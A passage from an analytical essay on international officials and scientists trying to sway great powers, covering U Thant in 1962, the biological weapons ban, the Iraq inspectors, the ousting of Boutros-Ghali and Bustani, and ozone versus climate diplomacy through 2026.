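Dorn and Pauk also credit Thant with promoting the central bargain, in which the Soviet Union would remove its missiles and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. Thant suggested it in the Security Council on 24 October, two days before Khrushchev offered it to Kennedy. But Thant said he had taken the idea from a speech by Cuba's president, and the historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow think a Soviet official may have suggested it to him. Khrushchev settled out of fear, telling his colleagues on 28 October that they had to retreat to prevent a nuclear war. He had not yet heard that Kennedy was also secretly offering to remove American missiles from Turkey.

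Kennedy also planned to use Thant if the secret offer failed. On Kennedy's orders, Rusk dictated a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, for Thant to make, proposing the removal of both sets of missiles. Kennedy could then have publicly accepted from the UN a trade that he was unwilling to accept publicly from Khrushchev. Rusk disclosed the plan 25 years later, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Would Have Made '62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says*.

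Thant mostly gave the two leaders a dignified way to do what they already wanted. Without him they would probably have reached much the same deal, but with a greater risk of a clash at sea first. In *Gambling with Armageddon*, Sherwin (2020) goes further, suggesting that the crisis might have ended in violence without the UN. Thant did not make such claims for himself. In *U Thant helped save the world from nuclear war in 1962*, his grandson Thant Myint-U (2025) explains that a Secretary-General was often unwilling or unable to take credit, while governments were eager to.

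Thant's attempts to end the Vietnam War make a useful comparison because he held the same job, with more prestige than before. Stephen Schlesinger (2014), reviewing research by Bernard Firestone, describes how Thant proposed talks to President Johnson in August 1964, then a conference in Rangoon, then a three-point plan that began with a halt to American bombing. Johnson rejected them all. After Thant criticised American policy at a press conference in February 1965, the White House became even less friendly towards him. North Vietnam also rejected his efforts in 1967.

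Kennedy had valued Thant's impartiality because it made an American proposal acceptable in Moscow. Johnson believed he could win by force and was not looking for a way out, so he saw an impartial mediator as just a critic who held a prominent office. He privately called Thant naïve.

### The 1969 report and the end of American germ weapons

In December 1968 the UN General Assembly asked Thant for a study of chemical and biological weapons. Experts from fourteen countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, wrote the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1969), which appeared on 1 July. They agreed that nobody could reliably predict or contain the effects of such weapons. In a foreword, Thant urged governments to stop making them and to join the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits their use in war. He also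 asked them to affirm that the Protocol covered tear gas. The United States had signed the Protocol but not ratified it.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons. The American programme had just become militarily effective after 25 years of work, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, and over the next three years the government destroyed its entire stockpile. Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union dropped its objections in 1971, and in April 1972 governments began to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making and keeping such weapons.

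Thant's report deserves only a little of the credit. The White House had ordered a review of the subject on 28 May 1969, five weeks before the report came out. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the paper officials produced for the review, lists the report among the pressures on American policy, but in a single entry shared with arms control proposals in Geneva and New York. The other entries are a series of accidents and disputes over testing, transport and storage, the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and proposed restrictions in Congress.

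Unlike Thant, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was a long-time friend of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. He had helped organise a petition against biological weapons that more than 5,000 scientists signed. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), Kissinger took up the subject with him after they ran into each other at an airport. Meselson wrote private papers for officials, including one in September 1969 on the Geneva Protocol.

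Meselson's influence is easiest to see in a narrower decision about toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but that chemists can sometimes make in a laboratory. Nixon's announcement had not settled what to do about them, and the army could argue that a synthetic toxin was a chemical weapon and therefore still allowed. In January 1970 Meselson circulated a paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", and in February Nixon renounced toxins too. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* says Nixon did so because of Meselson alone. That is probably too generous, but the dates fit, and few politicians would have had a firm opinion on the question before an expert explained it. According to Haas's account, experts have the most influence in these conditions.

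Military doubts about germ weapons probably mattered more to the main decision. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and the wind can blow them back on the side that released them. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little need of them, and poorer states might learn from American research how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to end the programme, and only the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued for keeping part of it. The National Security Archive points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so it seems to have been a small sacrifice for Nixon.

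Protest over Vietnam gave Nixon a reason to make a humane gesture, but the one he chose, renouncing germ weapons, did not affect the war. American troops there were using tear gas and herbicides. In December 1969 the General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that the Geneva Protocol prohibited both, with the United States voting against. Nixon had taken Thant's advice on germ weapons, which his armed forces could do without, but rejected it on the chemicals they were using.

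The Soviet Union signed the convention, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson found this plausible in the 1980s, but after the Soviet collapse he led the team that proved it false. Even a scientist with excellent contacts had been unable to tell from outside that Soviet conduct had got worse after the government changed its public statements and commitments.

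### The inspectors before the Iraq war

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to prove that it had given up its banned weapons. Two international officials had to check. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, ran UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer, headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled nuclear weapons.

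Both sides could quote Blix's first full report, in January 2003. He said Iraq had let inspectors into every site they asked to see, promptly in all but one case, but had to do more on "substance" (UN News, *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'*, 2003). He added that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted that it had to disarm. American officials cited that remark with approval, and at that point his independence was helping them.

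His report of 7 March was less convenient. Iraq had so far destroyed 34 of its Al Samoud 2 missiles, whose range exceeded the legal limit. Blix (2003) told the Council in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks." Inspectors had followed up intelligence about mobile germ laboratories and underground factories and had found neither. But Iraq had produced few new documents, and only 10 of the 38 people inspectors wanted to interview privately had accepted their terms. The Council had demanded "immediate" cooperation, and Blix would not say that Iraq had provided it. He thought the remaining work would take months, even if Iraq helped.

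ElBaradei was more definite, concluding that there was "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear-weapon programme". His inspectors had made 218 visits to 141 sites, according to UN Security Council records. The American government had argued that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and its design papers, purchase records and committee minutes supported this. ElBaradei also reported that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were "not authentic". His inspectors had compared them with real letters from Niger's government, and the form, contents and signatures did not match.

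American intelligence officers privately agreed with ElBaradei that the documents were forged. Four days after he announced his finding, the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) stated that the CIA did not dispute it, and that the United States had expressed doubts about the documents when it handed them over in February. On 16 March Vice-President Dick Cheney nevertheless said on television that ElBaradei was wrong about Iraq's nuclear programme.

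The inspectors had more success with other governments. France, Russia and Germany had proposed longer and tougher inspections, with a deadline for each unresolved problem. Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, argued on 7 March that the missiles' destruction showed peaceful disarmament was possible. Others in the Council replied that Iraq had still not made a strategic decision to comply, according to the United Nations (2003). Millions of people had marched against a war on 15 February, and on 1 March Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from Turkish territory. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a second resolution to authorise force, but they could not find nine votes, and France threatened a veto. They gave up on the resolution on 17 March, and the UN evacuated its inspectors the next day. On 19 March, the day the war began, Blix presented his programme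 of remaining work to the Council, which "naturally took no decision", as he wrote in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (Blix, 2003).

The invasion went ahead partly because the American government had decided on it long before. In July 2002 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service told the prime minister that Washington now saw military action as inevitable, according to minutes leaked in 2005. By March 2003 more than 200,000 American and British troops were in the region, and keeping them there through the summer would have been expensive and awkward. Congress had authorised war the previous October, and most Americans supported it. The marches were largest outside the United States, where people could not vote President Bush out.

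The inspectors also could not prove that Iraq had no weapons. They could report only that they had found none, and after the attacks of September 2001 Bush was unwilling to accept the remaining uncertainty. Blix himself later wrote that he had suspected Iraq was still hiding something. The Bush administration's underlying concern was what Saddam Hussein might do in the future, which no inspection could settle.

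The threat of invasion had helped the inspectors too. Blix told the Council that strong outside pressure might well explain why they had much less trouble than their predecessors in the 1990s. He probably could not have had his extra months without an army nearby, and its commanders did not intend to wait.

Blix and ElBaradei made it harder for the United States to win the Security Council's approval for invading Iraq, so it fought with fewer allies. They did not prevent the war, and there is no sign that they delayed it. In 2004 an American-led search concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

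### Removing officials who cause trouble

By then the United States had twice shown that it would remove an international official it disliked. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian diplomat, had become Secretary-General in 1992. In June 1996 the Clinton administration announced that it would oppose a second term. It said he had been too slow to reform the UN's bureaucracy and that Congress would not pay America's debts to the UN, then more than $1 billion, while he remained. On 19 November fourteen of the fifteen members of the Security Council voted for him, but the United States vetoed him.

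In his memoir, *Unvanquished*, Boutros-Ghali blamed the loss of his second term on American electoral politics and his disagreements with Washington. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president in 1996, had mocked his name at rallies. Boutros-Ghali had resisted American calls for air strikes in Bosnia, and in May 1996 he had published a UN report on Israel's shelling of a UN base in Lebanon, against American advice. Richard Clarke, then a White House official, later confirmed part of this account. He wrote that he, Madeleine Albright (then ambassador to the UN) and a few colleagues had made a secret pact to replace Boutros-Ghali, hoping that other countries would join in. None did, but the American veto was enough to block his reappointment. Congress did not agree to pay most of the American debt to the UN until 1999, three years after the removal of Boutros-Ghali, who had supposedly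 been the obstacle to payment.

José Bustani of Brazil was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and checks that states destroy their stocks. Its members unanimously reappointed him in 2000 for a term running to 2005. In early 2002 the United States demanded that he resign, accusing him of financial mismanagement, demoralising his staff and taking on tasks outside his job. He refused. The United States had no veto in the organisation, so it needed other members' votes to remove him. A motion of no confidence failed in the executive council in March. The United States, which paid 22% of the budget, threatened to withhold its money, then called a special conference of all member states. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

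Bustani believed the real reason the United States wanted him out was Iraq. He had been trying to persuade its government to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have brought in his inspectors and weakened the case for an invasion. He also said that John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, had given him 24 hours to leave and made a threatening remark about his children. Bolton denied that Iraq was the motive and said Bustani was a poor manager. The organisation was short of money, though Bustani blamed member states that paid late. His claim about Iraq fits what the British minutes record about American planning three months later, but no published American document proves it.

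In 2003 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment cases from many international bodies, ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. It reasoned that international officials could not be independent if governments could remove them at will. The tribunal awarded him damages, but another diplomat already had his job.

In both cases the great power had accepted the official's independence on other subjects, but objected when he acted without its consent on something it cared about. Washington, for example, wanted an impartial chemical weapons agency to inspect Russia because Moscow would never have admitted inspectors sent by Washington. A great power benefits from an official's impartiality when it wants a rival to accept a finding or proposal, but may turn against the official when the next finding goes against it.

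A superpower's ability to punish an official depends partly on how that official is appointed. ElBaradei had embarrassed the Bush administration more than Bustani had, and in 2005 it tried to deny him a third term. But no country has a veto when the IAEA's board chooses its director, and this time the Americans found almost no support. The board reappointed ElBaradei in June, and he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

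Nobody can count the officials who have kept quiet to protect their jobs or budgets. In September 2004, eighteen months after the invasion of Iraq began, Kofi Annan called it illegal. He had become Secretary-General because of the American veto in 1996, but by 2004 he was in his second term and could not expect a third.

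## Why did the appeal work on ozone and fall short on climate?

In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. By 1996 rich countries had almost stopped making them. In December 1997 many of the same governments agreed in Kyoto to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The United States never ratified that treaty, and the world now emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990. Scientists warned about both problems, and the same UN official, Mostafa Tolba, took up both warnings. Protecting the ozone layer was cheap, and the United States led the effort. Appeals on climate have drawn many promises from the United States and China, but emissions have depended more on the prices of gas, solar panels and batteries.

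### From spray cans to the stratosphere

The ozone layer, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up in the stratosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) became popular in refrigerators because, unlike earlier coolants, they were not flammable or toxic. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, foams and, above all, spray cans.

CFCs are dangerous to ozone because they are stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over years they drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine, which can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000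 ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that doesn't react with ozone.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this idea in 1974. It was a calculation, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. But a 1971 estimate suggested that losing 1% of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year (Sunstein, 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). A senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told senators that the chemists' hypothesis was "purely speculative".

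After heavy press coverage, American shoppers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, before there was proof that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. In 1978 the government banned CFCs in most spray cans. Grundmann (2018) points out in *Ozone and climate governance* that giving them up was easy because companies could already supply pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. The United States had accounted for nearly half the world's CFC use. Scientists and consumers had therefore changed a great power's conduct years before it accepted any international commitment.

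The momentum faded in the early 1980s, when new calculations predicted smaller losses of ozone and the Reagan administration at first showed little interest. In 1982 American negotiators indicated that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known earlier what they knew by then. In 1983, with a new head at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the United States began asking other countries to copy its ban, a step that would have cost American firms almost nothing. European governments refused, and European leaders accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". Their voters cared less about ozone, and CFC exports mattered to Britain, the home of the chemical company ICI.

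### Tolba and the road to Montreal

Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist, ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) until 1992. UNEP held a first conference on the ozone layer in March 1977, and negotiations began under UNEP in 1981. They led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which provides for research and shared data but requires no cuts (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026).

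Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since 1957. No model had predicted this. Researchers later worked out that clouds form in the stratosphere during the polar winter, and that reactions on their surfaces release chlorine from the compounds that normally hold it. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine rapidly destroys ozone. But the best evidence that CFCs had caused the ozone hole came from research flights whose results appeared only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. The negotiators all knew about the hole, but they officially left it out of their calculations.

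Tolba first tried to stop governments from using scientific disagreement as an excuse. In the early 1980s they could choose among six reports on ozone. *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann 2002) reports that Robert Watson of NASA persuaded the scientists to write a single international report, which came out in 1986. In April 1987 UNEP also had modellers run their calculations on the same assumptions, and the results were close enough for Tolba to tell delegates that they could no longer hide behind the science.

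Tolba then moved the hardest bargaining from the full meetings to small private sessions with the heads of the most important delegations. He circulated draft terms as his own, so that a government could accept them without appearing to give in to a rival. He was open about wanting deep cuts. José Bustani lost his job at the chemical weapons agency for doing less, but Tolba was pressing for something the United States also wanted.

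American environmental groups such as the Natural Resources Defense Council also lobbied the reluctant governments in Europe and Japan, and American embassies argued the scientific case. By April 1987 the environmentalists had attracted so much attention in Britain that its government asked the State Department to restrain them.

The Americans had proposed an eventual cut of 95%, while the European Community wanted only a freeze. The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries could increase their use, up to a limit, for ten years before making cuts. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that did not join, so a firm could not escape the rules just by moving its factory.

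An obituary republished by the environmental group AFED calls Tolba one of the most important architects of the protocol. He probably deserves that description for his part in the deal between the Americans and Europeans, which might have taken longer or been weaker without him. There is no sign that he changed the American position, which officials in Washington had settled among themselves.

### What persuaded Washington?

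Those officials had disagreed sharply. The EPA wanted deep cuts, but the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews regulations for the president, was sceptical. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action. The deciding factor was a later study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost.

Haas gives most of the credit to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) describes how they persuaded some individuals and took control of several of the channels through which governments made decisions. By influencing the United States and DuPont, they changed the situation every other government and firm faced.

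Deciding who belonged to the community is difficult. Following Haas, UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Rowland, Molina and Watson as members, but also Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and John Negroponte, Benedick's superior at the State Department. If the officials who made the policy were members, it is partly true by definition that the community influenced policy. The interesting question is how scientists won over people like Benedick, and a list of members doesn't show this.

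Karen Litfin's book *Ozone Discourses* (1994) gives more weight to how people framed the evidence. According to India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, Litfin argues that knowledge and power shape each other, and that competition between different kinds of knowledge was critical in the negotiations. For example, the EPA's analysts pointed out that CFCs last so long that they would have to be cut by about 85% just to keep the amount of chlorine in the air steady. That made a freeze look inadequate without any new discovery. Litfin's account also explains how the British and American governments could read the same 1986 assessment and reach opposite conclusions, which suggests that agreement on the science need not lead to agreement on policy. But Britain also had ICI to protect, so economic interests explain the disagreement equally well.

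Sunstein uses EPA figures to argue that the United States supported the ozone protocol out of self-interest. The agency expected the protocol to cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3,575 billion. Even if no other country had joined, the American benefits would have been $1,373 billion. The treaty was still worth having, because the EPA expected half the ozone layer to disappear by 2100 without controls, 49% if the United States acted alone, and 1.2% with the treaty.

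Such figures depend on guesses about skin cancer as far ahead as 2165 and on how much weight to give people not yet born. Daniel Magraw, commenting on a version of Sunstein (2008), questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is a reliable method. But the estimated benefits are 170 times the cost, so the estimate could be far off and still support the treaty.

DuPont's interests also favoured international limits on CFCs, at least by the end. The company had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and decided to revive the research in 1986, before the protocol, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). That year it broke with the rest of the industry by supporting limits. European rivals suspected that American firms had already developed substitutes in secret. In 1988 the head of DuPont's Freon (its CFC brand) division spoke of a billion-pound market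 for alternatives, according to Dialogue Earth.

Still, DuPont had asked only for a limit on growth, so its interests do not explain the 50% cut. The company probably would not have looked for expensive substitutes without the threat of regulation, since customers were happy with CFCs. Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, rejects the theories that the treaty was produced by a chemical firm's pursuit of profit or by expert consensus.

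These explanations are connected. The economists could put a price on skin cancer only because scientists had told them how much ozone would disappear, and DuPont stood to gain only once governments were likely to restrict CFCs. In the nuclear cases, leaders often had military or diplomatic reasons to stop testing or give up a weapon, but no government had a reason to give up CFCs until chemists told it that they were dangerous. Without Molina and Rowland, somebody else would have discovered the problem eventually, perhaps after the Antarctic hole appeared, but the United States would not have had a decade of experience without CFC sprays. On the available evidence, ozone is the clearest success scientists have had with a great power, though interests help explain why it came so easily.

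### Tightening the treaty

On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later an expert panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was declining well beyond Antarctica. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. It may have been ready to stop anyway, but the timing suggests that the scientists' findings at least determined when it made the announcement. The panel's report came out six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, so Sunstein cannot be right to count it among the findings that prepared the way for the agreement.

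In London in 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and two years later rich countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996. By then ICI had developed substitutes too, and Britain had become an advocate of tougher controls. China stayed out of the original protocol but joined in 1991, largely because the London meeting had set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change and because staying out threatened its trade.

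Companies also influenced which chemicals governments did not restrict. The 1987 protocol left out HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do. DuPont invested in HCFCs as a stopgap, while ICI moved more decisively to chemicals that contain no chlorine. Falkner shows that the American and European negotiating positions then diverged in the same way, with the Europeans (except the French) wanting to phase out some HCFCs early.

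The treaty has ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The ozone layer should recover during this century. The one serious relapse came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2013. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government raided factories, and emissions fell again. Scientists abroad had changed conduct in a closed state by measuring the air. They could point to a treaty China had already joined, and the factories were also breaking Chinese law.

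### Villach, Toronto and the IPCC

In October 1985 scientists met in Villach, Austria, under UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions. They attended as individuals, much as participants did at the early Pugwash conferences. After counting the effects of methane and other gases as well as carbon dioxide, they concluded that serious warming could come decades sooner than people had thought and suggested that governments consider a treaty. Tolba pressed the American secretary of state, George Shultz, to act.

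Campaigners and sympathetic officials then tried to set a target. In June 1988 more than 300 scientists, officials and others met in Toronto, a few days after the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming was already under way. The conference called for a 20% cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. No government was obliged to follow it, and by 2005 emissions had risen by about a third.

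By then Washington wanted a slower and more official process. The State Department and the EPA were open to a treaty, but the Energy Department distrusted the Villach report, which independent scientists had written without governments' approval. The agencies agreed to ask for a new assessment that governments would oversee. In November 1988 UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

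Scientists write the IPCC's reports by assessing published research. Governments nominate many of the authors, comment on drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Since they aim for consensus, a single country can hold up a sentence for hours. Some American officials liked this process because it kept scientists and UN officials from getting ahead of governments again, as they had at Villach. It also helped the scientists, because a government that had approved a summary would find it harder to dismiss later, and diplomats from rival countries could at least start from the same text.

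Grundmann argued in 2002 that the founders drew the wrong lesson from ozone. In his view, the single assessment had mostly legitimized controls, while scientists who campaigned in public did more to bring them about. Europeans trusted the IPCC to persuade the Americans, so they never ran a campaign in the United States like the one American groups had run in Britain.

The criticism is plausible, but more publicity might not have helped much. Grundmann counted articles about the greenhouse effect in leading newspapers in the weeks around four climate conferences and found 158 in Germany's Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and 83 in The New York Times. Around the Kyoto conference, however, when attention mattered most, the German paper ran 50 and the American paper 53, and the United States still did not ratify the treaty.

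### Kyoto and the Senate

In 1992 the United States signed and quickly ratified the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, after insisting that it contain no binding limits on emissions. Three years later, under President Clinton, the United States agreed to negotiate binding limits. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. The resolution opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set limits for rich countries without new commitments from developing ones in the same period. Even the ozone treaty had given developing countries extra time, so they were very unlikely to accept commitments on the same schedule as rich countries.

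In Kyoto that December, American negotiators accepted a 7% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2008–12. Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. On the scale of words, talks, commitments and conduct, American policy had reached commitments on paper, but the signature had no practical force.

Sunstein again explains the result by costs. In an influential study, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the most likely cost to the United States was $325 billion, about fifteen times the EPA's figure for the ozone treaty. An industry-funded study predicted the loss of 2.4 million jobs and an annual cost of $2,700 to the average household. Sunstein considers those figures wildly inflated, but they received wide publicity. An early analysis by the Clinton administration had estimated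 that a family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year.

Other countries had not made great sacrifices either. Russia agreed to keep its emissions at the 1990 level when they had already fallen 30% below it. Germany promised an 8% cut when the collapse of East German industry had already reduced its emissions by 10%. Sunstein expected many countries to break their promises, but those that stayed in the protocol met their targets, some by buying permits from others. Easy targets made this possible. Meanwhile, emissions grew quickly in China, which had no target.

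### Paris and the climate secretariat

In Paris in 2015, governments tried a different method, in which each country would set its own target and explain every five years what it would do next, with no penalty for missing its target. The negotiators also kept the American Senate in mind. On the last day, the United States noticed that the draft said rich countries "shall" make economy-wide cuts, and had the word changed to "should" so that President Obama could join without the Senate's consent.

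The climate convention's secretariat had been seeking more influence. It had grown from 44 people in 1996 to about 500, but in 2009 one researcher described it as living in a "straitjacket", because powerful governments feared for their economies and watched it closely. *The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change Secretariat as an orchestrator* (Hickmann, Widerberg and colleagues, 2019) describes how the secretariat then began to work through cities, companies and campaign groups.

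The climate secretariat's Momentum for Change initiative, launched in 2011, gave awards to successful climate projects. Governments had not authorised such publicity, so its head, Christiana Figueres, raised money from the Gates and Rockefeller foundations and others, which left governments with no official way to object. In December 2014 the secretariat helped launch two larger schemes. The Lima–Paris Action Agenda encouraged joint projects by governments, cities and firms, and an online platform called NAZCA recorded their individual promises, listing 12,549 by 2017. The secretariat hoped governments would agree to more in Paris if they could see that their own cities and businesses wanted it.

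This probably helped the mood of the negotiations. But in *The Evolution of International Environmental Bureaucracies*, Hickmann and colleagues admit that it is open to question whether the schemes had a discernible impact, and much of their evidence comes from interviews with the secretariat's own staff and its partners. The timing is a bigger problem, because the United States and China announced their main targets together in November 2014, a month before the two larger schemes began. The United States aimed to cut emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels by 2025, and China aimed for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030.

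China had its own reasons to act. Severe smog in Beijing in the winter of 2013 had made citizens angry about coal, and although they could not vote on energy policy, the government promised a "war on pollution".

Small island states had more visible success with the wording of the agreement. They had campaigned for years to limit warming to 1.5°C, since 2°C could leave some of them uninhabitable, and in Paris countries agreed to pursue efforts to meet the lower limit. Governments then asked the IPCC to study that limit, and in 2018 it reported that meeting it would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. Net-zero targets soon became common, and in 2020 China promised carbon neutrality before 2060. The island states had changed the standard by which everyone judged climate policies, but this did not necessarily change the policies themselves.

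### School strikes and a court opinion

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, a Swedish schoolgirl, began skipping school to protest outside her country's parliament. The protest spread, and on 20 September 2019 organisers counted about four million people at marches. Six weeks later President Trump gave formal notice that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. In China the authorities soon stopped a teenager who tried to hold a strike in the southern city of Guilin.

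The movement had more success in the United States after the next election. Young activists had pressed Democrats to make climate a priority, and President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy. The activists do not deserve all the credit, since the act also depended on senators who wanted factories in their states and on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. In July 2025 a Republican Congress repealed many of its incentives.

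A group of law students in the Pacific tried another route. They persuaded Vanuatu's government to ask the UN General Assembly to seek an opinion on states' climate duties from the International Court of Justice, and in 2023 the Assembly agreed without a vote. At the hearings, both the United States and China argued that the climate treaties should be the main source of those duties. The court disagreed, and in July 2025 its judges unanimously found that states also have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not they have joined a treaty. A state that fails to act, for instance by not regulating its fossil fuel producers, may owe compensation to those it injures.

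The opinion does not bind the United States or China. It may still help people who sue their own governments, because national judges can cite it. Getting the court to reject a legal argument made by two great powers was an achievement for a small country whose appeals had produced mostly sympathetic speeches. The opinion has not yet led to a measurable cut in American or Chinese emissions.

### Promises and emissions in 2026

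The second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, as *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes. That month, Trump also ordered the United States to leave the climate convention and the IPCC. The country has now joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice, changing course after presidential elections.

American emissions have swung much less than the country's commitments to climate agreements. By 2024 they were about a fifth below their 2005 level. They had fallen under presidents of both parties, mainly because power companies replaced coal with cheaper gas and later with wind and solar power. They rose again in 2025. Government policy, especially subsidies, made some difference.

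China's promises have been steadier but cautious. In September 2025 Xi Jinping announced that China would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. This was its first target for an absolute cut, and much smaller than European governments had wanted. China now emits about a third of the world's carbon dioxide. Its emissions were roughly flat from early 2024 to the end of 2025, several years before it had promised they would peak, although it was still building coal plants. In 2024 it added more solar capacity than the United States had installed in total.

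Price explains much of this. Solar panels and batteries both cost about 90% less than in 2010, and China makes over 80% of the world's panels. It also imports most of its oil, so electric cars make it less dependent on foreign suppliers. These are good reasons for a great power to cut emissions even if campaigners have no influence on it.

But campaigners helped lower the price of solar panels. The German Greens, who had grown out of the environmental and antinuclear movements of the 1970s, joined the Social Democrats in 2000 to pass a law that guaranteed producers of solar power a high price for twenty years. German households paid for it through their electricity bills, and the demand helped Chinese manufacturers build large factories and learn to make panels cheaply. The Greens may have changed China's emissions more this way than the people who tried to persuade Beijing.

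### Why the same appeal had different results

Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, according to research Grundmann cites. A few dozen people could settle the industry's future, and a negotiator could meet most of them. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, farms, cars and heating in every country, so many more people can block a decision.

Fossil fuel companies also had more to lose from regulation than CFC producers did. CFC producers fought regulation for more than a decade, and American oil and coal interests used similar methods when they funded sceptical scientists in the 1990s. But CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell its customers another chemical. A coal company has no substitute to sell, so it can keep resisting for as long as it has money, and the workers and towns that depend on it can use their votes to oppose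 regulation.

People could also picture ozone loss as a hole in a shield, and many Americans worried about skin cancer. Climate change shows up as heatwaves, floods and fires, which also happened before, so it is harder to blame any one of them on emissions. This difference matters less than it once seemed to, because the United States has withdrawn further from the talks since 1997 even though the harm has become far more visible.

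Cost and the availability of substitutes seem to have mattered most. They have also changed most since Kyoto, which allows a rough test of this explanation. Sunstein predicted in 2007 that the United States would ratify a climate treaty only if the costs appeared to fall or the benefits to rise. The costs have since fallen a great deal and, as one would expect, China's emissions have stopped growing. The United States left anyway, which shows that a cheap substitute is not enough when another country sells it.

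China is now in roughly the position DuPont was in in 1986, with a large business in replacements for fossil fuels and much to gain if other countries adopt them. The United States, the world's largest producer of oil and gas, looks more like Britain did when ICI wanted to keep selling CFCs. Britain changed its policy within about three years, once ICI had a substitute to sell, but American oil companies would have much more to replace.

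## Can a weapons ban pushed by campaigners and small states change the great powers?

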